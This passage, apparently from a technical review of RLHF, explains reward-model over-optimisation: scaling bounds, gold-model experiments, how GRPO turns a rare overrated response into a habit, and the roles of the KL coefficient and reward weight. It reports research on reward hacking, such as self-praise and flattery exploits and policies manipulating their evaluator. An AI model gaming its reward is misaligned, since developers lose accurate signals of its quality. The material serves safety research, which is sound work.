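The bound combines two limits. The first is that moving a policy by $K$ nats of KL divergence can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same square-root relation that Bai and colleagues observed. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses, and the expected reward of any other response is the average, because nothing is known about it. At best, a policy can pick the best response it has data on, and the highest of $2M$ normal draws is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ standard deviations above the mean.

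This kind of ceiling explains why true reward plateaus, but not why it falls. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Average proxy reward then equals average true reward under every policy, so maximising this proxy harder could never make the policy worse. True reward must therefore fall because real proxies, unlike this ideal one, tend to overrate the responses that optimisation favours.

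Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the $n$ that gave the highest gold reward in best-of-$n$ sampling, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the peak gain with $R^2 = 0.992$.

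A curve based on plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference was not statistically detectable. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ (0.954 against 0.951). For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the exact formula. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

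The theory also suggests a KL budget of about $\ln(pM)$, which for 300,000 comparisons is at most 12.6 nats. This is too low to serve as a limit for PPO, which needs more KL for the same gain. For comparison, Bai and colleagues' runs typically stayed below 100 nats. The experiments accompanying the theory used best-of-$n$, up to about 8 nats, and a mathematical reweighting of the same fixed responses that approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised RL. They involved no policy training or human raters.

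The fall in gold reward can also be more pronounced when the proxy has less training data or when noise is added to its labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both effects in a best-of-$n$ experiment with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. With some proxies, gold reward fell as soon as sampling increased, so even slight optimisation against a sufficiently poor reward model can be harmful.

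### Replications with online training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the gold-model experiment with PPO and openly available models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers. Each run lasted 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL coefficient (0.0001). They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, which matters because a single PPO run can be unrepresentative. They then collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model over four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the last round in every variant they tried.

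The same problem appears with a larger policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained Alpaca-7B against a proxy fitted to 30,000 gold-labelled examples. It tested existing methods, including several forms of PPO, and most of them over-optimised.

Wolf and colleagues justified their small policy partly by the earlier finding that policy size didn't affect the shape of the curve. That finding may not hold generally. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training Pythia models with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. With 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, KL grew steadily and the policy didn't immediately collapse, but with 2.8 billion, similar values of KL came with severe over-optimisation. Results were also highly sensitive to the learning rate, so size may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the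 cause, a KL threshold that worked for one of these models could have failed badly for another.

Over-optimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions and measured its gold score on a separate set of health questions. Both the proxy and gold scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by about 3 points by step 600, while the proxy had climbed to 72%. A policy trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak gold score within the same number of steps. Both policies answered questions from outside their training sets, so part of the decline might come from poor transfer to new questions rather than errors in the rubric scores.

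The newest of these experiments, from October 2026, fits least well with the idea that a more accurate reward model can always bear more optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used an online form of DPO to train policies to write stories. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a language-model judge picked the better one for the DPO update. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and the policies between 0.6 and 8 billion. A frozen judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold verdicts.

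Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while others answered directly. When the policy and a trained reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. These are Elo ratings, which summarise many pairwise comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 302 points means that the gold judge would choose the peak policy's story over the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time. An off-the-shelf reasoning judge of the same size led to a lower peak but a higher rating at step 460, 542.

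At every size, the reasoning judges predicted held-out gold verdicts more accurately than the judges that answered directly. But the policies trained with the direct judges had higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons, reaching 961 in the 4-billion-parameter case. Some half-trained reasoning judges were also better for training policies than later, more accurate versions. These results count against the earlier suggestion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust.

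This comparison may favour the judges that came out ahead. Like them, the gold judge answered directly and had supervised training, so it may share some of their errors and overrate the policies they trained. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked its verdicts on the policies' stories against human opinion.

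## How training finds a reward model's blind spots

We can write the proxy reward of any response as its true reward plus an error, with both rewards on the same scale:

$$\hat r(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + e(x, y).$$

A blind spot is a kind of response for which $e$ is large and positive. Training raises the average of $\hat r$, and the update is the same whether a high score came from $r^*$ or from $e$. Training can therefore find a blind spot as long as the policy occasionally produces an overrated response, even if the policy has no information about the reward model's errors.

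### How one response becomes a habit

In an invented example, a policy that answers medical questions ends about one answer in a thousand with a sentence assuring the reader that the answer is complete and accurate. The reward model greatly overrates these answers. Under GRPO with eight responses per prompt, about 0.8% of groups contain at least one of them. In one such group, seven ordinary responses each score 1, which is also their true reward. The eighth is a poor answer with a true reward of 0, but it scores 4 because it has the closing sentence.

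The mean score is 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.99, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 1.375}{0.99} \approx -0.38 \quad \text{(ordinary)}, \qquad \frac{4 - 1.375}{0.99} \approx +2.65 \quad \text{(exploit)}.$$

The update makes the exploit more probable and the seven better answers slightly less probable. If training had used the true rewards, the advantages would have had the same sizes but opposite signs, with +0.38 for each ordinary answer and −2.65 for the exploit.

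Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that flipped advantage signs like these often cause reward hacking. The sign determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely, so errors that leave it unchanged do less harm. If the eighth answer had been good, with a true reward of 2, a score of 4 would still have overrated it, but either value would have given it an advantage of +2.65.

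Standardising the scores can reinforce a slight overrating as strongly as a large one. When seven of eight responses tie, the advantage of a higher-scoring eighth is always $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whether it scores 1.1 or 400. Ono and colleagues mainly use Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the other seven responses scored 1, Dr.GRPO would give a score of 4 an advantage of about 2.6 and a score of 400 an advantage of about 349.

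The more common the habit becomes, the more often training reinforces it. Once 10% of answers have the closing sentence, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one, so the policy gets far more updates in its favour. When seven of the eight answers have it, each of those gets an advantage of +0.38 and the remaining ordinary answer gets −2.65. When all eight have it and score the same, every advantage is zero, so training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. If the reward model scores two such sentences higher than one, the first answer with two becomes the new outlier and the process repeats.

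The habit can also spread to other prompts, because a language model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes the sentence more likely after a question about asthma may also make it more likely after one about diabetes. The reward model usually stays fixed, so an exploit that earns extra reward at step 100 will still earn it at step 1,000. The policy gradually moves towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where there is less reason to trust the scores.

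Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a heavily over-optimised policy, with a KL of 250 nats. Most of the summaries follow one template, even though the posts cover subjects as different as taking up gymnastics, a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, and a roommate's rent. Somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite" a reasonable offer or an obvious interest, followed by three question marks. This is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with an insult and "pls halp". Misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise" also recur across posts. The researchers note that the summaries still give the rough gist, so the policy hadn't lost its ability to summarise. But the training comparisons are unlikely to have included much text like this.

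### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Some errors in a reward model do not make true reward fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* interprets its curves using four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose that true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, that the error averages zero, and that $\mu$ is the mean true reward. Among responses with a given proxy reward $\hat r$, the expected true reward is

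$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r] = \mu + (\hat r - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The fraction is the share of a gain in proxy reward that is also a gain in true reward. If true reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the share is 1/1.25, or 80%. Responses with a proxy reward 2.5 above the mean then have a true reward only 2.0 above the mean, on average. The other 0.5 is error, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors.

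This effect alone cannot make true reward fall. The share is a fixed positive number, so a higher score means a higher expected true reward. Even if the error had nine times the variance of true reward, 10% of any gain in score would still be a gain in expected true reward. The same is true of a policy's average reward if the policy chooses among responses by score alone, as best-of-$n$ does. The relationship also holds approximately when the error stays within narrow limits. It can fail when the error has heavier tails, which affects how well a KL penalty works.

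True reward did fall in the gold-model experiments, so there must have been another cause. The paper's main candidate explanation is the extremal effect, in which the relation between proxy and true reward changes outside the range of the training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the responses that raters compared. The reward model may then keep giving higher scores to longer answers, far past the length at which readers lose patience. In other experiments, the OpenAI researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when short ones would have been better. The closing sentence in the medical example works similarly if raters rarely saw it in bad answers.

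The causal effect occurs when the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. It will then also reward padding, which adds no information. According to the paper, the causal effect should look much like the regressional one in its experiments, with proxy gains that do not become true gains. Padding also wastes readers' time, so true reward could fall.

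These explanations map onto the fitted curves, where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline. The paper attributes the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward to the regressional effect, and most of $\beta$ to the extremal effect. That would explain why $\beta$ shrinks as reward models grow, since larger ones may extrapolate better. But the experiments did not separate the effects, so this is an interpretation.

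The adversarial effect occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022 the researchers thought their GPT-3-series models were not powerful enough to do this, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that are. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that optimisation can teach a policy to treat its evaluator as something to manipulate. An exploit alone is poor evidence that a policy has learned this, because the loop described above produces exploits even when the policy has no strategy.

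### Length, flattery and other weak points

A preference for length is one of the oldest documented biases in reward models. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labellers compare each edited summary with the original. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made a summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model. So the reward model could recognise improvements well enough, but it scored them too low when they shortened the summary.

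The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the originals, but this was not simply an exploit, because with a limit of 48 tokens, extra words often meant better coverage of the post. When the researchers statistically adjusted for length, people's preference for the trained policies' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points. After this adjustment, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

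The researchers also tested their reward models on pairs in which one summary was deliberately made worse. The larger model scored the original summary above a version with people's roles swapped 97.4% of the time. But it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Another test added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 25% of the time. The pleas for help in the over-optimised summaries look like an extreme form of this. The policy that wrote them was trained against an earlier reward model, so the connection is only a guess.

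*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared models' preferences with people's for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, it used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, by over 50% on the paper's measure of miscalibration. They differed least on structure, at about 15%, because people also tended to prefer structured answers. Language models used as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and favoured flattering answers more than people did.

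These comparisons identify features that a policy could exploit, but they don't test whether training would find them. A policy may produce a feature too rarely for the loop to start, or the feature may be too hard to write reliably. Formatting is also less clearly a blind spot than is often assumed, at least until a policy uses far more lists and headings than people want.

### Exploits against judges and rubrics

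In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted blind spots in the reward and observed the policy learn to exploit them. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge checked for one planted feature and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it was present. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response's own quality and a specific output format. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to gain from the feature instead of from better answers.

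The policy learned to exploit the planted feature in six of the eight runs, though the time it took varied widely. On the instruction-following tasks, particular words took hold around step 116, the output format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. On health questions, self-praise and blessings both took hold within the first 100 steps. In the two runs without an exploit, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. This fits the loop, which can start only once the policy produces the feature by chance.

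They found that the features that took over early had been about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. They measured this over the first 60 steps of each run, before any exploit had taken hold, by dividing the odds that a successful response contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. The ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 for the features that took over early. It was 0.53 and 0.57 for the two slowest exploits, so successful responses were less likely to contain them. A plausible reason is that updates rewarding a good answer also make its other features more probable. Six runs provide only suggestive evidence, but training may find exploits soonest when they occur alongside good work.

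Once an exploit took hold, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the output format, possibly because the policy was worse at writing it. When the researchers directly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded only 66% of the time for the format, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three.

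Training with the self-praise bonus also made the model worse on separate benchmarks. Its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test and from 42.8 to 36.1 on health questions, whereas training without a planted bonus raised the scores to 33.3 and 47.4. On Arena-Hard, however, where another language model compares pairs of answers, the instruction-following policy with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the comparison judge rewarded the same habits. If so, checking a policy with a second judge can miss an exploit that raises scores from both judges.

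Planted features are useful for studying the loop, but we can't learn from them which errors real judges make. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied those errors directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria a response met, and in others the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the verdicts without affecting training.

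Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which a policy had newly gained credit, weighted by importance, were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern as the run with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

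Part of this rise may simply reflect the policy running out of easy real improvements, which makes judging errors a larger share of the new credit even if their number stays the same. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions. Its score there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

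The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across the four main runs fell into three groups of similar size:

- Some responses met part of a compound criterion, such as naming a drug's benefit when the criterion asked for its benefit and its main risk.
- Others never stated what the criterion required, and the judge inferred it from context.
- In the rest, the response covered the right topic but missed the specific claim.

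The weak judge produced about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. These exploits look much less strange than Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries, so someone skimming the responses could easily miss them.

### Why better accuracy is not enough

Building a more accurate reward model helps, as the runs with GPT-OSS-120B show. But developers usually measure accuracy on ordinary responses, so they can miss the model's errors on exploits, which are unusual.

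Suppose a reward model badly overrates one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses. A test set of 5,000 pairs would contain about one such response, and getting that pair wrong would lower measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A training run that samples two million responses, as Ziegler and colleagues' runs did, would include about 200 even if they never became more common, and training does make them more common while the test set stays the same.

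*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other responses may be misleading. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers about 70% of the time on the supervised models' summaries, but only 62% of the time on a trained policy's summaries. Some of this drop reflects harder comparisons, because labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 70% to about 60%.

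Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors harm training, while others are harmless or even helpful. In its experiments, versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted a policy's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained against it can be weak in practice too. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports results for eight models that it classes as strong. Their accuracy ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on downstream tests. The least accurate of the eight produced the best policy, though the policies' scores were so close that their order probably means little. The results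 do not show which policies had over-optimised, but they suggest that a gain of several points in accuracy does not guarantee a better policy.

A reward can also be accurate by its own standard and still omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found this even with their strong judge. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained policy had gained mostly on completeness and on criteria for whether an answer mentioned something, but its answers had become less factually correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics rewarded extra claims and did too little to penalise wrong or unnecessary ones, so a judge that applied them perfectly would still have rewarded these answers.

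## What the KL coefficient and the reward weight do

How common an exploit becomes depends on how much it adds to the score and how much the KL penalty subtracts. The reward weight $w$ scales the gain and the KL coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. For the standard objective, we can calculate exactly where the two balance.

### The best policy for the objective

For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of the weighted score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio that makes up the KL. Both terms fit inside one logarithm:

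$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[w\,\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{w\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The numerator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

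The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Lambert gives this derivation with $w = 1$, and Ziegler and colleagues already used the result in 2019. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

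The best policy depends on the two coefficients only through their ratio, $w/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ gives the same best policy as doubling $w$, so a developer who doubles the reward weight also loosens the KL constraint, intentionally or not. Multiplying both by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

The ratio has a gradual effect when scores are well behaved, but not when there are blind spots. If the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy's average score is $w\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the reference policy's, and its KL is $(w\sigma/\beta)^2/2$. With $w = \sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain is 4 points and the KL is 8 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain and quadruples the KL, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL, as Bai and colleagues observed.

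### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose an exploit scores $\Delta$ points more than every other response to a prompt. The best policy multiplies the exploit's odds under the reference policy by $\exp(w\Delta/\beta)$. For example, suppose the exploit has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy, $\Delta = 2$ and the reward weight $w$ is 1. Ordinary responses have proxy and true rewards of 0, while the exploit has a true reward of −1.

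| $\beta$ | Share of exploits | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.54% | 0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 0.4 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 5.7 | +1.38 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 9.2 | +2.00 | −1.00 |

Halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 makes almost no visible difference to how often the policy uses the exploit, which stays rare. Cutting it further to 0.2 makes the exploit the policy's usual answer. The exploit's share of answers rises from 10% to 90% as $\beta$ falls from about 0.29 to 0.18, so a developer who found $\beta = 0.5$ safe would have had little warning.

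The exploit reaches 50% when $w\Delta/\beta$ equals the logarithm of the starting odds against it, which is 9.2 here and gives a $\beta$ of about 0.22. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, making the exploit much rarer lowers the $\beta$ at which it reaches 50% only modestly. For an exploit 100 times rarer, that $\beta$ is about 0.14.

In this example, lowering $\beta$ never raises the true reward, but real policies also have ways to improve both rewards. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are better than the rest, and their proxy and true rewards are both 1. As $\beta$ falls from 1, these responses become more common and mean true reward rises, peaking at about 0.78 near $\beta = 0.24$. At that peak, the exploit makes up only about 5% of responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ it makes up 96%, and mean true reward is −0.91.

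As $w/\beta$ increases, the best policy's mean true reward on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward over that policy's own responses. True reward therefore stops rising when this covariance reaches zero, as it does at the peak described above. The covariance can be well above zero under the reference policy and still turn negative later, because increasing $w/\beta$ gives more weight to responses with high proxy reward.

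Uncertainty about the reward also matters more as $\beta$ falls. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a distribution of plausible scores. If that distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, averaging the exponential over it is equivalent to using a score of $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so responses with uncertain scores get a bonus. With $\sigma = 1$, the bonus is 0.5 points at $\beta = 1$ and 2.5 points at $\beta = 0.2$, and the latter is more than the exploit's advantage in the example. The paper proposes a cautious version that subtracts this amount instead, but the work is theoretical and does not test the proposal in training.

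### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, and real runs usually stop well before that point. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each KL by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their policies fell clearly short of that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. So the number of steps, the learning rate and the clipping in PPO also determine how much optimisation pressure the policy has been under.

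Runs with no KL penalty show this most clearly. With $\beta = 0$, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with no penalty and scored it with a separate, larger reward model. Averaged over five seeds, that model's score peaked at a KL divergence of about 27 nats with PPO and 39 with GRPO. Both methods produced moderate policies earlier in training, and a developer could have stopped there without using a KL penalty.

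Training does not reinforce a response that the policy never samples, however high it would score. According to the formula, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a billion and an advantage of 5 points would make up 99% of the best policy's responses at $\beta = 0.2$. Yet two million samples from the reference policy would have only a 0.2% chance of including it. Training could still reach the exploit in stages by first reinforcing similar but more common responses. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores how habits spread between prompts.

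*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that two ways of loosening the KL constraint gave different results despite having the same theoretical end point. One keeps $\beta$ fixed but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. If each stage converges, two stages tilt the original reference twice, giving $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(2\hat r/\beta)$, and $i$ stages have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $i$. The constraint therefore loosens at each stage, even though $\beta$ stays the same. The other procedure keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ directly. Lowering $\beta$ gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward than leaving it fixed, but replacing the reference did better still.

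The choice of algorithm may matter at any KL coefficient. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its own algorithm with PPO at several values of $\beta$, and GPT-4o mini preferred the new algorithm's responses at every value. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### Holding KL at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let the program adjust $\beta$ after each batch:

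$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the KL target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12. The relative error is 0.5, which clipping reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If KL stays this high, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 batches. When KL is below the target, $\beta$ falls in the same way, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones.

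With this controller, the reward weight has little lasting effect. If a developer doubles $w$, KL rises above the target and the controller raises $\beta$ until it has roughly doubled too, which restores their original ratio. The developer must now choose a KL target instead of a coefficient, and the target doesn't control which changes in the policy's behaviour produce that KL. In the example above, a target of 5.7 nats would allow the policy to produce the exploit 69% of the time.

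They also published samples from policies trained with no KL penalty. The reward was a estimate of how positive a text was, made by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy's continuations were gibberish, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily" after both a romantic passage and a question about a man who might have missed a flight that exploded. The average score was about +8, which corresponds to an estimated 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

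An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, made the text a little less repetitive, but it was still gibberish. The tilting formula suggests that this is because the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that picks every token uniformly at random. Almost everything that reference policy produces is gibberish, so the penalty does not push the trained policy towards English.

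A penalty for moving away from a real language model keeps the text fluent, but fluent text can still be bad. In another of their runs, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy regularised towards natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in coherent prose, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

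### When the reward weight matters

GRPO standardises the scores in each group, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the advantages the same. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes this for a single objective. With no KL term and no other reward, a larger reward weight therefore changes almost nothing. The small remaining effect comes from a constant that many programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Under Dr.GRPO, a tenfold weight makes the advantages ten times as large, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

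When there is a KL penalty, the effect of the reward weight $w$ depends on where the program applies the penalty. If the program subtracts the penalty from the score before standardising, standardising rescales both together and $w/\beta$ still sets the balance between them. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss afterwards, so standardising removes $w$ but leaves the penalty unchanged. The balance then depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of scores within the group, and the tilt is roughly $\exp(\hat r/(\beta\sigma))$. A one-point difference in score counts ten times as much against the penalty when $\sigma$ is 0.1 as when it is 1. If a policy's responses become more alike in score, the penalty therefore constrains it less, even if $\beta$ stays the same.

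With several rewards, the weights determine which one wins when they disagree. Suppose an exploit gains 2 points from a reward model for helpfulness and loses 3 points on a factuality check. The total tilt is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,w_{\text{help}} - 3\,w_{\text{fact}}}{\beta}\right).$$

With both weights at 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the exploit's odds fall by a factor of about 150. If the developer doubles the weight on helpfulness, the odds rise by the same factor instead. The factuality check still penalises the exploit every time, but the helpfulness reward mistakenly given to the exploit now outweighs the penalty. Something like this seems to have happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

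The weights in a configuration file may not reflect each reward's influence. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a weight of 1, but within a group the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. After GRPO standardises their sum, a typical difference in the first reward moves the advantage six times as far as a typical difference in the second. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias towards high-variance rewards as a cause of reward hacking, and corrects it by rescaling each reward according to its variance. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that a large-scale reward also dominates the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the sum. Dividing by it doesn't change the rewards' influence relative to each other, but it does affect how strongly the whole group influences the update.

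Changing the weights may also fail to change which objective the policy mainly optimises. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. This is probably because few sampled responses succeed on the hard objective, so raising its weight changes few rewards. Giving credit for the easy objective only when the response also met the harder one worked better than a larger weight alone.

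### Why coefficients do not transfer between papers

Published KL coefficients vary widely. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, and Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. We cannot tell from these numbers whose constraint was tightest.

The scale of the reward is one reason. If one reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, the first needs a coefficient five times as large for the same tilt. Standardising the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but not everyone does.

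Another reason is that some programs sum the KL over all the tokens in a response, while others average it. For a 200-token response, the sum is 200 times the average, so a coefficient of 0.001 on the sum is equivalent to 0.2 on the average. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually add the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty over its tokens.

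How a program differentiates the penalty can matter even more. A natural mistake is to sample responses, average $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over them and differentiate that average as part of the loss. The penalty then adds only noise, because a policy's probabilities sum to 1 and so the average gradient of $\log \pi$ over its own responses is zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an incorrect estimate, which did not enforce the constraint at any value of $\beta$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that the plain log-ratio gave correct gradients and stable training as part of the reward, but biased gradients and unstable training as part of the loss.

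GRPO's usual penalty, also part of the loss, uses a different estimate:

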